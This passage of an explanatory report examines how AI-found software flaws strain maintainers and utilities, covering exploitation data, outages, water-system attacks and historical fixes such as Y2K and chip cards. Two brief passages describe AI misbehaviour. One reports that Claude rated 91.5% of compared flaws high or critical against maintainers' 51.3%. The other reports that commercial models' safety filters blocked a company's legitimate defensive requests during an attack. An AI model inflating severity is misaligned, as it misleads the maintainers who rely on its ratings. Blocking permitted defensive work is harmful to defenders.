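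Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had a much worse experience than the 94.2% average would suggest. By early November he had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity. One project can't disprove an average across hundreds, and curl's code has had unusually close scrutiny. But among the flaws whose ratings Garrity could compare in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so a maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings would give nearly every flaw high priority.

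### What a well-staffed project can do

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. This was more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older model. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), Mozilla's engineers added the AI search to their existing automated testing.

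Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, can test a repair and decide when to release it. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so a release soon reaches users. Anthropic reports a similar contrast between companies and volunteers. In three weeks, companies used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects and counted only 75 patches. The comparison isn't exact, because companies chose what to fix and nobody has published a check of the companies' patches, but the difference is still large.

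The biggest software makers are also releasing more security fixes. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) counts 3,686 for the desktop version of Google Chrome from January to October, up from 270 in all of 2025. This shows that an organisation can greatly increase its repairs when it pays for the work, but it isn't evidence that flaws are running out. Firefox 160 still fixed almost 100 catalogued flaws, ten releases after the one that fixed 271, though Mozilla may not have counted both totals in the same way.

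### Are attackers using the flaws?

Attackers have exploited few of the newly found flaws so far. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) summarises VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Across all flaws, they exploited about 200 within 31 days of publication, similar to The Next Web's figures of 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

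The 1.3% figure covers only flaws that somebody reported and credited to AI, so it misses flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret. The share of exploited flaws that were first exploited on or before the day of publication is a better sign of what attackers discover for themselves. In VulnCheck's data, that share was 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026. If AI had already given attackers a large private stock of flaws, the share would probably have risen, though neither figure includes attacks that nobody noticed.

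The number of exploited flaws can also grow while the rate of exploitation stays the same. At VulnCheck's latest rate of 1.4%, attackers would use about 670 of 48,150 flaws, and 1,400 of 100,000. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November. It had recorded nearly 500 in the first half of the year, so the pace seems to have risen sharply since July, unless the two counts follow different rules. The more selective list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, grew much less, with 283 additions in roughly the first ten months of 2026 compared with 245 in all of 2025.

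Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a vulnerability's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one case, a VulnCheck decoy system recorded an exploitation attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after publication.

In June, before most of this, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 new entries. Gamblin and Leverett (2026) report in *The 2026 Vulnerability Forecast Update* that the count was then 46% above their original forecast. FIRST expected roughly double the work for teams that maintain code, but a steady load for teams that patch live systems, because only a small and stable share of flaws needs urgent action.

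The total had passed 66,000 by September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (2026). FIRST's reasoning about live systems could still be right, since it depends on how many flaws attackers use, not how many exist. Microsoft also delivers its fixes in monthly updates, so ten times as many fixes doesn't mean ten times as many installations. But a team can keep its workload steady only if it is willing to leave most flaws for later, and not every team is. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026).

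Tuskira illustrates how a company could decide which repairs can wait. Suppose the company runs 1,200 copies of nginx, a popular web server program, and nginx has a critical flaw. Many copies don't include the faulty component or have it switched off, and others can't be reached from the internet. After these checks, three copies need emergency work and the rest can wait for a routine update.

The 100,000 entries don't measure AI's effect on security either. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but researchers credit AI in only a small fraction of entries. VulnCheck can trace 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions other causes, including organisations clearing old backlogs and the growth of software. Linux's developers also give a CVE number to almost any bug that could affect a running system, as Canonical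 points out in a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

### The costs of haste

Every patch changes a working program, so it can break something. Suppose, for illustration, that each update had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage. A company that installed 100 updates a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one outage that year, and one that installed 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. Rapid patching could therefore cause more failures even if no individual patch got any worse.

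In November 2026, large American organisations had a series of outages within about a week, and many commentators blamed rushed security fixes. The stated causes below vary. They come mainly from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and, for Microsoft and the National Security Agency (NSA), from HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*.

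| Organisation | Stated cause | Link to security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Unclear, because Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable, which flooded an older system with data | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | None stated |
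| Apple | An internal update | None stated |
| NSA | Routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patches for PHP, a programming language |

The evidence for the broader claim that rushed fixes caused US outages is thin. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces it to three unnamed people who told The Washington Sun about private conversations between members of Congress, bank executives and the NSA. Stanciuc's outlet hadn't verified their account. Senator Mark Warner also blamed hurried fixes, but the former White House security official Anne Neuberger offered the explanation for the NSA only as a suspicion, according to Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything".

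A named official linked the NSA outage to security patches. The Microsoft outage may also be linked to patches, while the aviation outage looks like the result of a mistake during ordinary building work. Large organisations also had outages before AI found any flaws. Showing that rushed updates caused more of them would require comparing failures per update with earlier years, and none of these accounts includes that comparison.

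#### Secrecy is getting harder to keep

Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is also risky, because someone else is increasingly likely to find it in the meantime. The following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, who had seen several cases where one person found a flaw with AI and another researcher then found it independently. They decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Glasswing has had the same problem. Garrity counted 18 flaws in the ledger that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

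In models that assume a finite number of flaws, this kind of overlap favours the defender only once the repair is in use. Until then, it means that others may already know about the flaw.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes secrecy less effective, especially for open-source projects (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Google has since reported at least one criminal operation that turns newly released patches into attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

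Canonical has responded by moving to a two-week release cycle for the core of Ubuntu. It also aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. Workarounds like the firewall rule for CVE-2026-98432 are attractive because administrators can apply and reverse them quickly. CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines in June and now wants organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines exposed to the internet. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH in November, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

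### Would money, automation or a new language help?

Money helps where an organisation owns the code and can hire people to fix it, as Mozilla and Google do. It is harder to spend on a volunteer's project. Between May and November, open-source maintainers would have had to produce patches nearly seven times as fast as they did to keep up with Anthropic's reports alone. A funder could pay an existing maintainer to work full time, but a newcomer would need time to learn the code before safely reviewing a repair.

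FIRST's forecasters also think people are the bottleneck. They note that the number of published flaws often dips because analysts are on holiday or ill. Paying more analysts to check reports would spare maintainers some wasted effort, as curl's 19 false reports show. But it would speed up repair only if maintainers spend much of their time on bad reports, and nobody has measured that across projects.

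Automation helps most where a machine can check the result. OpenAI's system could confirm 1,700 of its candidate vulnerabilities by reproducing them, so human reviewers don't have to. AI can also write patches, but in controlled tests, stricter checks rejected a fifth or more of the AI-written security patches that had passed easier checks. Canonical now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. A company with thorough tests of its own may get fixes several days sooner this way, but a company without them replaces a known flaw with an unknown chance that the patch is faulty.

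Installing a fix is easier to automate than producing one, and browsers already update themselves. A faulty automatic update could reach millions of users at once, so developers can send it to a small share of machines first and stop if those fail. Automatic updates don't protect equipment that cannot be updated, or users whose system no longer gets free fixes. In September, about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktop computers in India came from Windows 10, whose users must join a paid programme to keep receiving security updates.

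#### Memory-safe languages

Changing the programming language could prevent many flaws. In C, which most of Linux is written in, the programmer has to keep track of which memory is still in use and how much each block can hold. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it. If a program tries to write past the end of a block of memory, Rust stops it, so an attacker may still be able to crash the program but can't use the error to take it over.

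In Anthropic's list of published findings, 65 of 95 CVE entries (68%) are labeled as memory errors. Of those 65, 21 are in just two projects, the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Rewriting the parts of a few programs that read untrusted files and messages might therefore remove a good share of such flaws. The list isn't a random sample, though. It contains only flaws whose period of secrecy has ended, and memory errors are easy for an automated search to confirm because they often crash the program.

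Most of the other 30 entries would remain if the software were rewritten in another language. They include faulty login checks and flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a database query. One of the most serious is in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices. The flaw allowed an attacker to forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The code checked the wrong thing, and the same error could occur in Rust. Rust code can also contain memory errors. One of the 65 is in a Rust file in the network monitor Suricata. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks, often because the code has to work with older parts written in C.

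Rewriting also takes maintainers' time, and one with 50 unanswered reports can't easily stop to replace the program. A rewrite can introduce new faults or drop a behaviour that other software depends on, and users have to install it like any other update. The maintainer could instead write new code in a memory-safe language and replace old code gradually, starting with the parts exposed to the internet. That would reduce the number of flaws reported in later years but do little about the reports already waiting.

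## Field evidence from critical infrastructure

Installing a security fix can take far longer at a water plant than in an office. Water, power and health services run partly on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switchgear. An attacker who reaches one of these computers might stop the pumps or change how much chlorine goes into the water.

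Utilities and hospitals that come to rely on an AI system are also exposed to failures that involve no attacker. The system may give bad instructions, or its supplier may have an outage or withdraw it. Protecting against attackers can make this exposure worse. For example, disconnecting a pump from the internet keeps hackers out, but it also cuts the pump off from any cloud AI service that controls when it runs.

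### The water attacks of July 2026

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer. In a water system, it might read the level in a tank and switch on a pump when the level falls. SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* reports that attackers struck the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had described similar incidents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that CISA later said over 100 water systems were targeted that month.

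The FBI notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) identifies two series of Rockwell Automation controllers as targets. The attackers simply changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing and in some cases couldn't run it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) adds that many of the controllers were connected to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between.

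Some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their plants by hand for a sustained period, according to CISA. Minnesota officials said the attacks there disrupted some utilities but didn't affect the safety of drinking water.

Operators who lose their screens at least know that something is wrong, but attackers with the same access can do worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official advisory from a week earlier warning that Iranian hackers had changed the program inside some controllers so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting anyone. In the July attacks, at least one organisation found altered program files after noticing that controllers at several sites no longer matched.

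The evidence that AI played a part is thin. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) calls the attacks "seemingly AI-assisted", but a security executive told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough to let the attackers in. The FBI and Minnesota hadn't publicly named a culprit by the end of July. AI can increase the scale of attacks. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, it already allows more systematic scanning for exposed equipment, which matters most to small utilities that attackers once had little reason to target.

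Utilities had plenty of warning that attackers were targeting their control equipment. In November 2023, attackers took over an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* gives the password as 1111 and cites a joint advisory that counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make across the United States, at least 34 of them at water systems. On 7 April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were disrupting water systems through widely used control equipment. The warning also covered energy and local government, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Disrupt US Critical Infrastructure via PLC Attacks*. More than three months later, attackers still found over 100 exposed water systems.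 Alerts are easy to send, but they work only if someone at each utility reads them and has time to act.

### Why operators can't just install updates

Updating a controller often means restarting it, and a restart in the middle of treatment can interrupt the supply. David Sequino of the security company OmniTrust told SC Media that advice to simply apply patches doesn't account for this. Operators therefore tend to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant has two evenly spaced shutdowns a year and fixes are released at random times, the average delay is three months, even if operators install every fix at the next shutdown.

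Controllers also stay in use much longer than office computers, often for 15 years or more, and the manufacturer may stop issuing updates well before the utility replaces them. If a controller is part of a safety system, such as one that shuts down an overheating boiler, engineers may have to test and certify the system again after any change. This caution is reasonable because a bad update to a chlorine pump, for example, could make people ill.

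Many operators lack the staff to do the work. Alex Fitzsimmons, who runs the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, said that some energy companies have one person for all their computers and no security specialist. *DOE CESER Unveils First Strategy Plan to Strengthen Energy Sector Security* (Jamison, 2026) quotes him as saying that these companies still have to defend themselves against foreign states. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, told SC Media that even without patching anything, a utility could need days or weeks to find its exposed devices, rebuild remote access, change passwords and check its backups. He said the Minnesota attacks suggested that a utility might have only hours.

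AI that helps manufacturers write fixes faster doesn't shorten any of these delays, as the security manager Daniel Bechenea points out in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. A patch might not have helped the controllers hit in July anyway. If a controller accepts commands from anyone on the internet who knows its factory password, fixing a flaw in its software doesn't remove that access.

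### Blocking the attacker's route

Because patching is slow, agencies mostly advise operators to keep attackers away from the equipment. CISA told water utilities to take their controllers off the public internet and route remote access through a secure gateway or a virtual private network, which encrypts the connection and can check who is connecting. It also recommended replacing default passwords, accepting connections only from approved addresses and keeping verified copies of each controller's program.

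Removing internet access has the strongest case of any of these measures, because it closes the route the July attackers used. It is less clear how many attacks it prevents. Measuring that would require comparing utilities that disconnected before July with similar ones that didn't, and accounting for attackers who then look for another way in. ITPro cites Verizon figures showing that software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into organisations of all kinds. The gateway also runs software that someone has to patch, but a utility can do that this week because restarting a gateway doesn't stop the pumps. The utility can hardly ever update the device that the gateway replaces.

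Connections are harder to find than to close. CISA warned that even utilities with good security should check again, because staff or contractors may have installed cellular modems that don't appear in any inventory or routine scan. A utility could disconnect every controller it knows about and still lose its water supply through an attack on one it missed.

Operators can also separate the control network from the office network, so that malware from an infected email doesn't reach the pumps. Hammer describes a 2020 attack on a gas company in which ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, spread from the office network to the control network. It encrypted the screens that operators watched but never touched the controllers, and CISA reported that the company never lost control. The case shows that attackers do cross from offices into control systems, but that getting part of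 the way may not be enough to take over the equipment. Separation also makes a faulty patch in one part of the network less likely to bring down the rest.

A one-way link, or data diode, separates networks more strictly. Its hardware can send readings out of a plant but cannot physically carry commands back in. Owl Cyber Defense (2026), which sells such links, announced designs in May that would let power companies export data from substations this way. The physics is convincing, but the announcement includes no results from utilities that use the links. A diode also doesn't stop malware brought in on a memory stick. It prevents engineers from fixing faults remotely, so some small utilities would probably add a modem to get around it.

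Manual operation has the best field record of the four. At Aliquippa, staff disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. In July 2026, water delivery in Minnesota continued while operators were locked out, and ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits staff at the affected plants with isolating their systems quickly and preventing major risks to public health. But these attackers mostly revealed themselves by locking people out. If the screens look normal, operators won't know to switch to manual unless they have an independent check, such as testing the water by hand or comparing the controller's program with a saved copy.

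### Help for utilities with no security staff

Most of these measures are easy for an expert but difficult for a town with two water operators. The largest offer of help came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved organisations access to AI models for cyber defence. The company committed $1 billion, with priority for water, power, local government and small banks, among others. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. OpenAI wants organisations to use it up within six months, by about March 2027.

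OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, and technical help, to the states and utilities affected by the summer's attacks. It says teams used this support to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, all without interrupting the water supply. It doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many controllers they secured. About 2,000 organisations were using Daybreak by September, but they include security companies, defence organisations and police forces. Participants in a meeting for utilities together serve more than half of the US population, but their attendance shows only that they are interested, not that their systems are protected yet.

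The most specific results come from national and EU agencies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped real attacks it had observed. The EU's cybersecurity agency found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. Both teams have many experts, so their success is weak evidence that a utility with one computer technician could do the same.

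OpenAI accepts that access alone isn't enough, and has announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides threat warnings and emergency help to thousands of American public bodies. The pilot would train an initial group of public-sector and water defenders and help them with repairs. This part of the programme best fits the July attacks, because a model can detect from a controller's settings that the password is missing, but somebody still has to go to the pumping station to replace the modem.

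OpenAI's October policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that governments require AI developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for more investment in cyber defence, and lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the problems that have persisted for decades. These proposals offer no protection until a government adopts and funds them.

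OpenAI also sells the tools it is giving away. In September it offered verified government bodies its general cyber-defence access at half price and charged the standard price for its more specialised models. If the $1 billion counts access at list price, the programme costs the company less than that. Utilities that build their routines around the subsidised tools may have to pay for them once the credits run out. The pledge came on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model it had placed in its "Critical" category for cyber capability. As with the OpenAI Foundation's grants, outsiders should evaluate the results.

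Other programmes are smaller and closer to what utilities need. In October the consultancy Accenture, the security company Dragos and the training organisation SANS launched a $10 million foundation for utilities with under $100 million in annual revenue. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation will provide up to 500 of them with software, hardware, training and help with installation. That averages $20,000 each, which could pay for quite a few gateways. But even if all 500 were community water systems, the foundation would reach only 1% of the about 50,000 in the United States. The foundation had only just started and had no results to report.

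The government's free help reaches more organisations but does less for each. Nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations have enrolled in CISA's vulnerability scanning, according to the Mint opinion piece *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*. A scan can reveal a utility's exposed controller but can't disconnect it, and it may miss a modem that nobody has recorded.

Contractors could raise coverage much faster. An earlier OpenAI plan, described by TechInformed, would reach small operators through managed security providers, firms that look after many customers' systems. One competent contractor can protect 80 towns that could never hire a specialist, but it can also repeat the same mistake in all of them. In July the FBI noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by third parties, so an attacker who had broken into one could use the same method on the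 next. A funder could start with the contractors whose standard set-up is unsafe, because correcting it would fix the problem for every customer who has it.

### When the AI service stops

A water company that uses AI to schedule its pumps, or a hospital that uses it to decide which scans a doctor should read first, can fail in a new way. Its AI supplier may serve thousands of other organizations, so they could all fail at the same time.

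On 18 November 2025, a configuration file at the internet company Cloudflare grew too large for the software that read it, and the software failed across Cloudflare's network. For several hours many people couldn't reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X, because all three sent traffic through Cloudflare. A customer who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in case one failed could have lost both at once, even though they come from competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The outage affected websites and chatbots, so it shows that competing services can depend on the same supplier, but not what would happen at a water plant.

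A second AI supplier helps less if it shares a dependency with the first. Suppose each supplier is unavailable for nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about half a minute a year. If three of the nine hours are caused by outages at a network company they both use, both will be down together for at least three hours. The second supplier still removes two thirds of the downtime, but the customer probably expected it to remove almost all of it.

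An AI service can also block defenders' requests while it is running normally. Mint describes a 48-hour attack in October 2026 on OpenCode, a company that makes a programming tool. OpenCode was using commercial AI models to defend itself until their safety filters, which are meant to prevent hacking, began to block its requests. It had applied to OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders before the attack, and its approval happened to come through during it. A utility that plans to rely on AI in an emergency should get approval beforehand. The piece also calls for a government emergency line that would give verified victims monitored access to unfiltered models for about 72 hours.

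Engineers can greatly reduce the harm from AI outages by keeping basic control inside the plant. For example, a cloud AI service might schedule a water company's pumps for when electricity is cheap, while a local controller starts them whenever the tank falls below 40% and stops them at 90%. If the service goes down, the company pays more for power but customers still have water. The same limits also protect against wrong instructions from a working AI system, since the controller can override one that would let the tank run dry. The company can easily test this by disconnecting the service for a day and checking that the tank stays within its limits.

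In May 2026 CISA asked operators to prepare for something similar in its CI Fortify guidance. According to POWER, the guidance was written for a war or other international crisis in which utilities might lose the internet, their telephone lines and their suppliers. Under the guidance, operators should work out how long they could run without outside connections, plan for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", and look for hidden dependencies. For example, a utility may have a perfect backup of its control software but find that it won't start without contacting the manufacturer's licence server. A company that has prepared for this kind of isolation has also done most of the work of preparing for an AI outage.

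| Remedy | What engineers can provide | What it also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback mode | Local controls with fixed safe limits | Managers willing to test it on a working plant |
| Second supplier | Software that can switch between AI services | Money for two contracts, and suppliers who disclose what they share |
| Manual control | Valves and gauges that people can use on site | Enough trained staff, and regular practice |
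| Emergency access to AI models | Identity checks and monitoring | Approval from the AI company, or a public body to arrange it |

US pipeline regulations already require operators to have a practised fallback to manual operation, according to Hammer. Other utilities are under less pressure to rehearse. A coalition has asked CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology, but Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* explains that such a directive would bind only federal civilian agencies. Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026) reports that CISA's October 2026 plan promises guidance on dependence on outside suppliers and mentions AI only briefly.

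Staffing may be the hardest part to fix. Hammer notes that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six. Those two can probably run it by hand for a night or a weekend, but CI Fortify asks for weeks or months, and two people can't do the work of six for that long. A utility could reduce the number of people it needs by automating more of the plant with equipment that works offline, or it could share trained operators with its neighbours. Sharing works only if the towns don't all need the operators at once, as they would in an outage at a common supplier.

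## How society-wide fixes were adopted

Gateways that could have kept attackers out of water systems in July 2026 had been on sale for years. Whether a fix spreads depends on who has to act, who pays and who benefits. Year 2000 computer date repairs, chip payment cards and the signing of telephone calls have been around long enough to show results. Provenance data and DNA order screening are at an earlier stage.

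### The repair of dates before 2000

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, which cost about a dollar per byte on one IBM computer of the early 1960s, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Such a program could read 2000 as 1900 and get a patient's age wrong by a century. Before 2000, engineers had found faults in medical devices, airport runway lights, and the controls of water and electricity networks.

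There were two main ways to repair a system that stored years as two digits. One was to store all four digits, which meant changing old records as well as programs. The other was to add a rule, for example that 00 to 29 meant 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 meant 1930 to 1999. Adding a rule was cheaper and let a repaired program keep using its old files, but the rule in this example would stop working in 2030.

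Every system with the Y2K bug had an owner who would suffer if it failed. A bank that couldn't calculate interest would lose money and customers, and it couldn't pass the problem on to anyone else or postpone the deadline. Owners therefore paid for most of the repairs themselves. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion.

Governments added pressure. In February and April 1997, senators asked six federal financial regulators how ready their industries were. The Senate Special Committee reports that the answers raised serious doubts, and that even in early 1999 several states were behind on repairs to federally funded programmes and some industries were extremely reluctant to disclose their progress.

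Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, also credited the repairs with preventing significant disruption to daily life. Both bodies existed to deal with the problem, so they had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

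Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the repair replied that those countries depended less on computers and received corrected software from foreign suppliers. Both sides may be partly right, because some repairs could have prevented serious failures while others fixed dates that nobody used. Nobody left a random sample of comparable systems unrepaired, so the benefit cannot be measured.

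A company that repaired 95% of its important systems before Y2K removed roughly 95% of the danger, because the failures were triggered by the date and not by someone searching for unrepaired systems. The same repairs may protect far less against a hacker, who may still do most of the damage if they can find the other 5%.

### Chip cards in the United States

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a stolen code is useless for the next payment.

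For years American banks and shops had little reason to switch to chips. A bank gained nothing from issuing chip cards if shops couldn't read them. Shops had to buy new terminals, but the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss if it was counterfeited. On 1 October 2015, the card networks made merchants who couldn't accept chips liable for counterfeit fraud at their tills, according to PYMNTS, a payments news site. A shop with $1,000 of counterfeit fraud a year, for example, now had a good reason to spend $500 on a terminal.

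The number of merchant locations that accepted Visa chip cards rose from 392,000 at the start of the migration to more than 3.1 million, almost 70% of American storefronts, at the end of 2018. Over roughly the same period, the number of Visa chip cards grew from 159 million to 511 million. By then 71% of Visa's American cards had chips. People rarely used the rest, and PYMNTS's *Visa* reports that about 98% of payment volume was on chip cards. Counting payments instead of cards gives a better idea of how much fraud the chips could prevent.

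Time reported the first results, which came from a small comparison. By late 2015, counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 18% at five merchants that had switched to chip terminals and risen by more than 11% at five that hadn't. In May 2016, merchants with chip terminals had 47% less counterfeit fraud than a year earlier, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Visa* (2016). By September 2018, it had fallen 80% since September 2015. A later release, Visa's *Chip technology helps reduce counterfeit fraud by 76 percent* (2019), gives a figure of 76%. All of these numbers come from Visa, which promoted the change.

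Counterfeit losses across all merchants, with and without chip terminals, fell by only 48% over the same period, according to a Visa summary. If merchants with chip terminals had suffered 70% of the losses in 2015, an 80% fall at those merchants would have cut the total by 56%, so losses at the other merchants must have risen by about a quarter to leave the total down only 48%. If their share had been 60%, losses elsewhere wouldn't have changed. The figures are therefore consistent with fraud moving to shops without chip terminals, but they don't prove it.

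Criminals could also move online, where a buyer types in the card number and the chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on cards used in person fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. Fraud on remote payments, including online ones, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud went up slightly. Online shopping was growing anyway, so some of this rise would have happened without chips. But a bank that counted only counterfeit cards would have overestimated how much money chips saved.

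Chip cards also kept their magnetic stripes, so customers could use them in shops with old terminals. This made the change much easier, but thieves could still copy the stripe and use the copy in shops that hadn't upgraded.

### Signed telephone calls

A scammer can make a phone display a bank's number while he calls from somewhere else. This is called spoofing, and cheap AI voices make it more useful to him. The American defence is a standard called STIR/SHAKEN, under which phone companies sign calls:

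1. The company that puts the call on the network attaches a signed statement about the caller and the number.
2. It chooses a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C usually means that it knows neither, for example because the call came from abroad.
3. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

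Congress passed a law in 2019 that led to a deadline of 30 June 2021 for phone companies to start digitally signing calls on internet-based networks. The FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, could grant extensions to companies that would struggle to comply (FCC, 2026). Phone companies had to install and run the signing system, but much of the benefit went to the people who received fewer scam calls. More than 1,900 companies were taking part in 2025, according to STI-GA (2026), the industry body that sets policy for the system.

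Five years after the deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026), which uses data from phone companies that buy TransNexus' software, found signatures on 54.8% of arriving calls. That was the highest share TransNexus had recorded, up from 44.4% the previous December (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*). TNS (2026), another supplier, found that the seven largest carriers signed about 85% of the calls they exchanged, compared with about 20% for the rest.

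One reason is that older networks can't carry the signature, so a call loses it if any part of the route crosses one (FCC, 2025). The law requires much less of these networks' owners, who only have to take "reasonable measures". Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes an FCC proposal that would give them two years to upgrade or adopt a substitute. TransNexus suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) that some phone companies send calls through old networks to hide where the calls came from. If so, these networks are helping criminals as well as delaying full coverage.

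#### When the signature is wrong

Signed calls can also carry the wrong grade. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, cites a banking association's study of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and health care providers. More than half of the calls had an A or a B. In another case, the phone company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. It had relied on its customer's word that the numbers were the customer's to use.

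A phone company can make this mistake honestly when a business gets its numbers from one company and places its calls through another, because the second company can't easily check who owns the numbers. But some companies also have a financial reason not to look closely, since they earn money from every call they carry. One analysis that the FCC cites traced 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 carriers. Removing those carriers might do more good than persuading hundreds of honest ones to sign, though new companies could take over their business.

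The grades help somewhat in identifying robocalls (automated calls). In August 2026, TransNexus classified 1.6% of A-graded calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded calls. But the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A phone company that trusted every A equally would therefore trust most of the calls signed by these ten companies, even though it should worry about them most.

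#### Did unwanted calls fall?

The table uses the Federal Trade Commission's counts of complaints from Americans about unwanted calls. The FTC's fiscal year begins in October, so the 2021 deadline for signing fell near the end of fiscal 2021.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 million | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 3.1 million | 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
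| 2024 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2025 | 2.6 million | 1.6 million |

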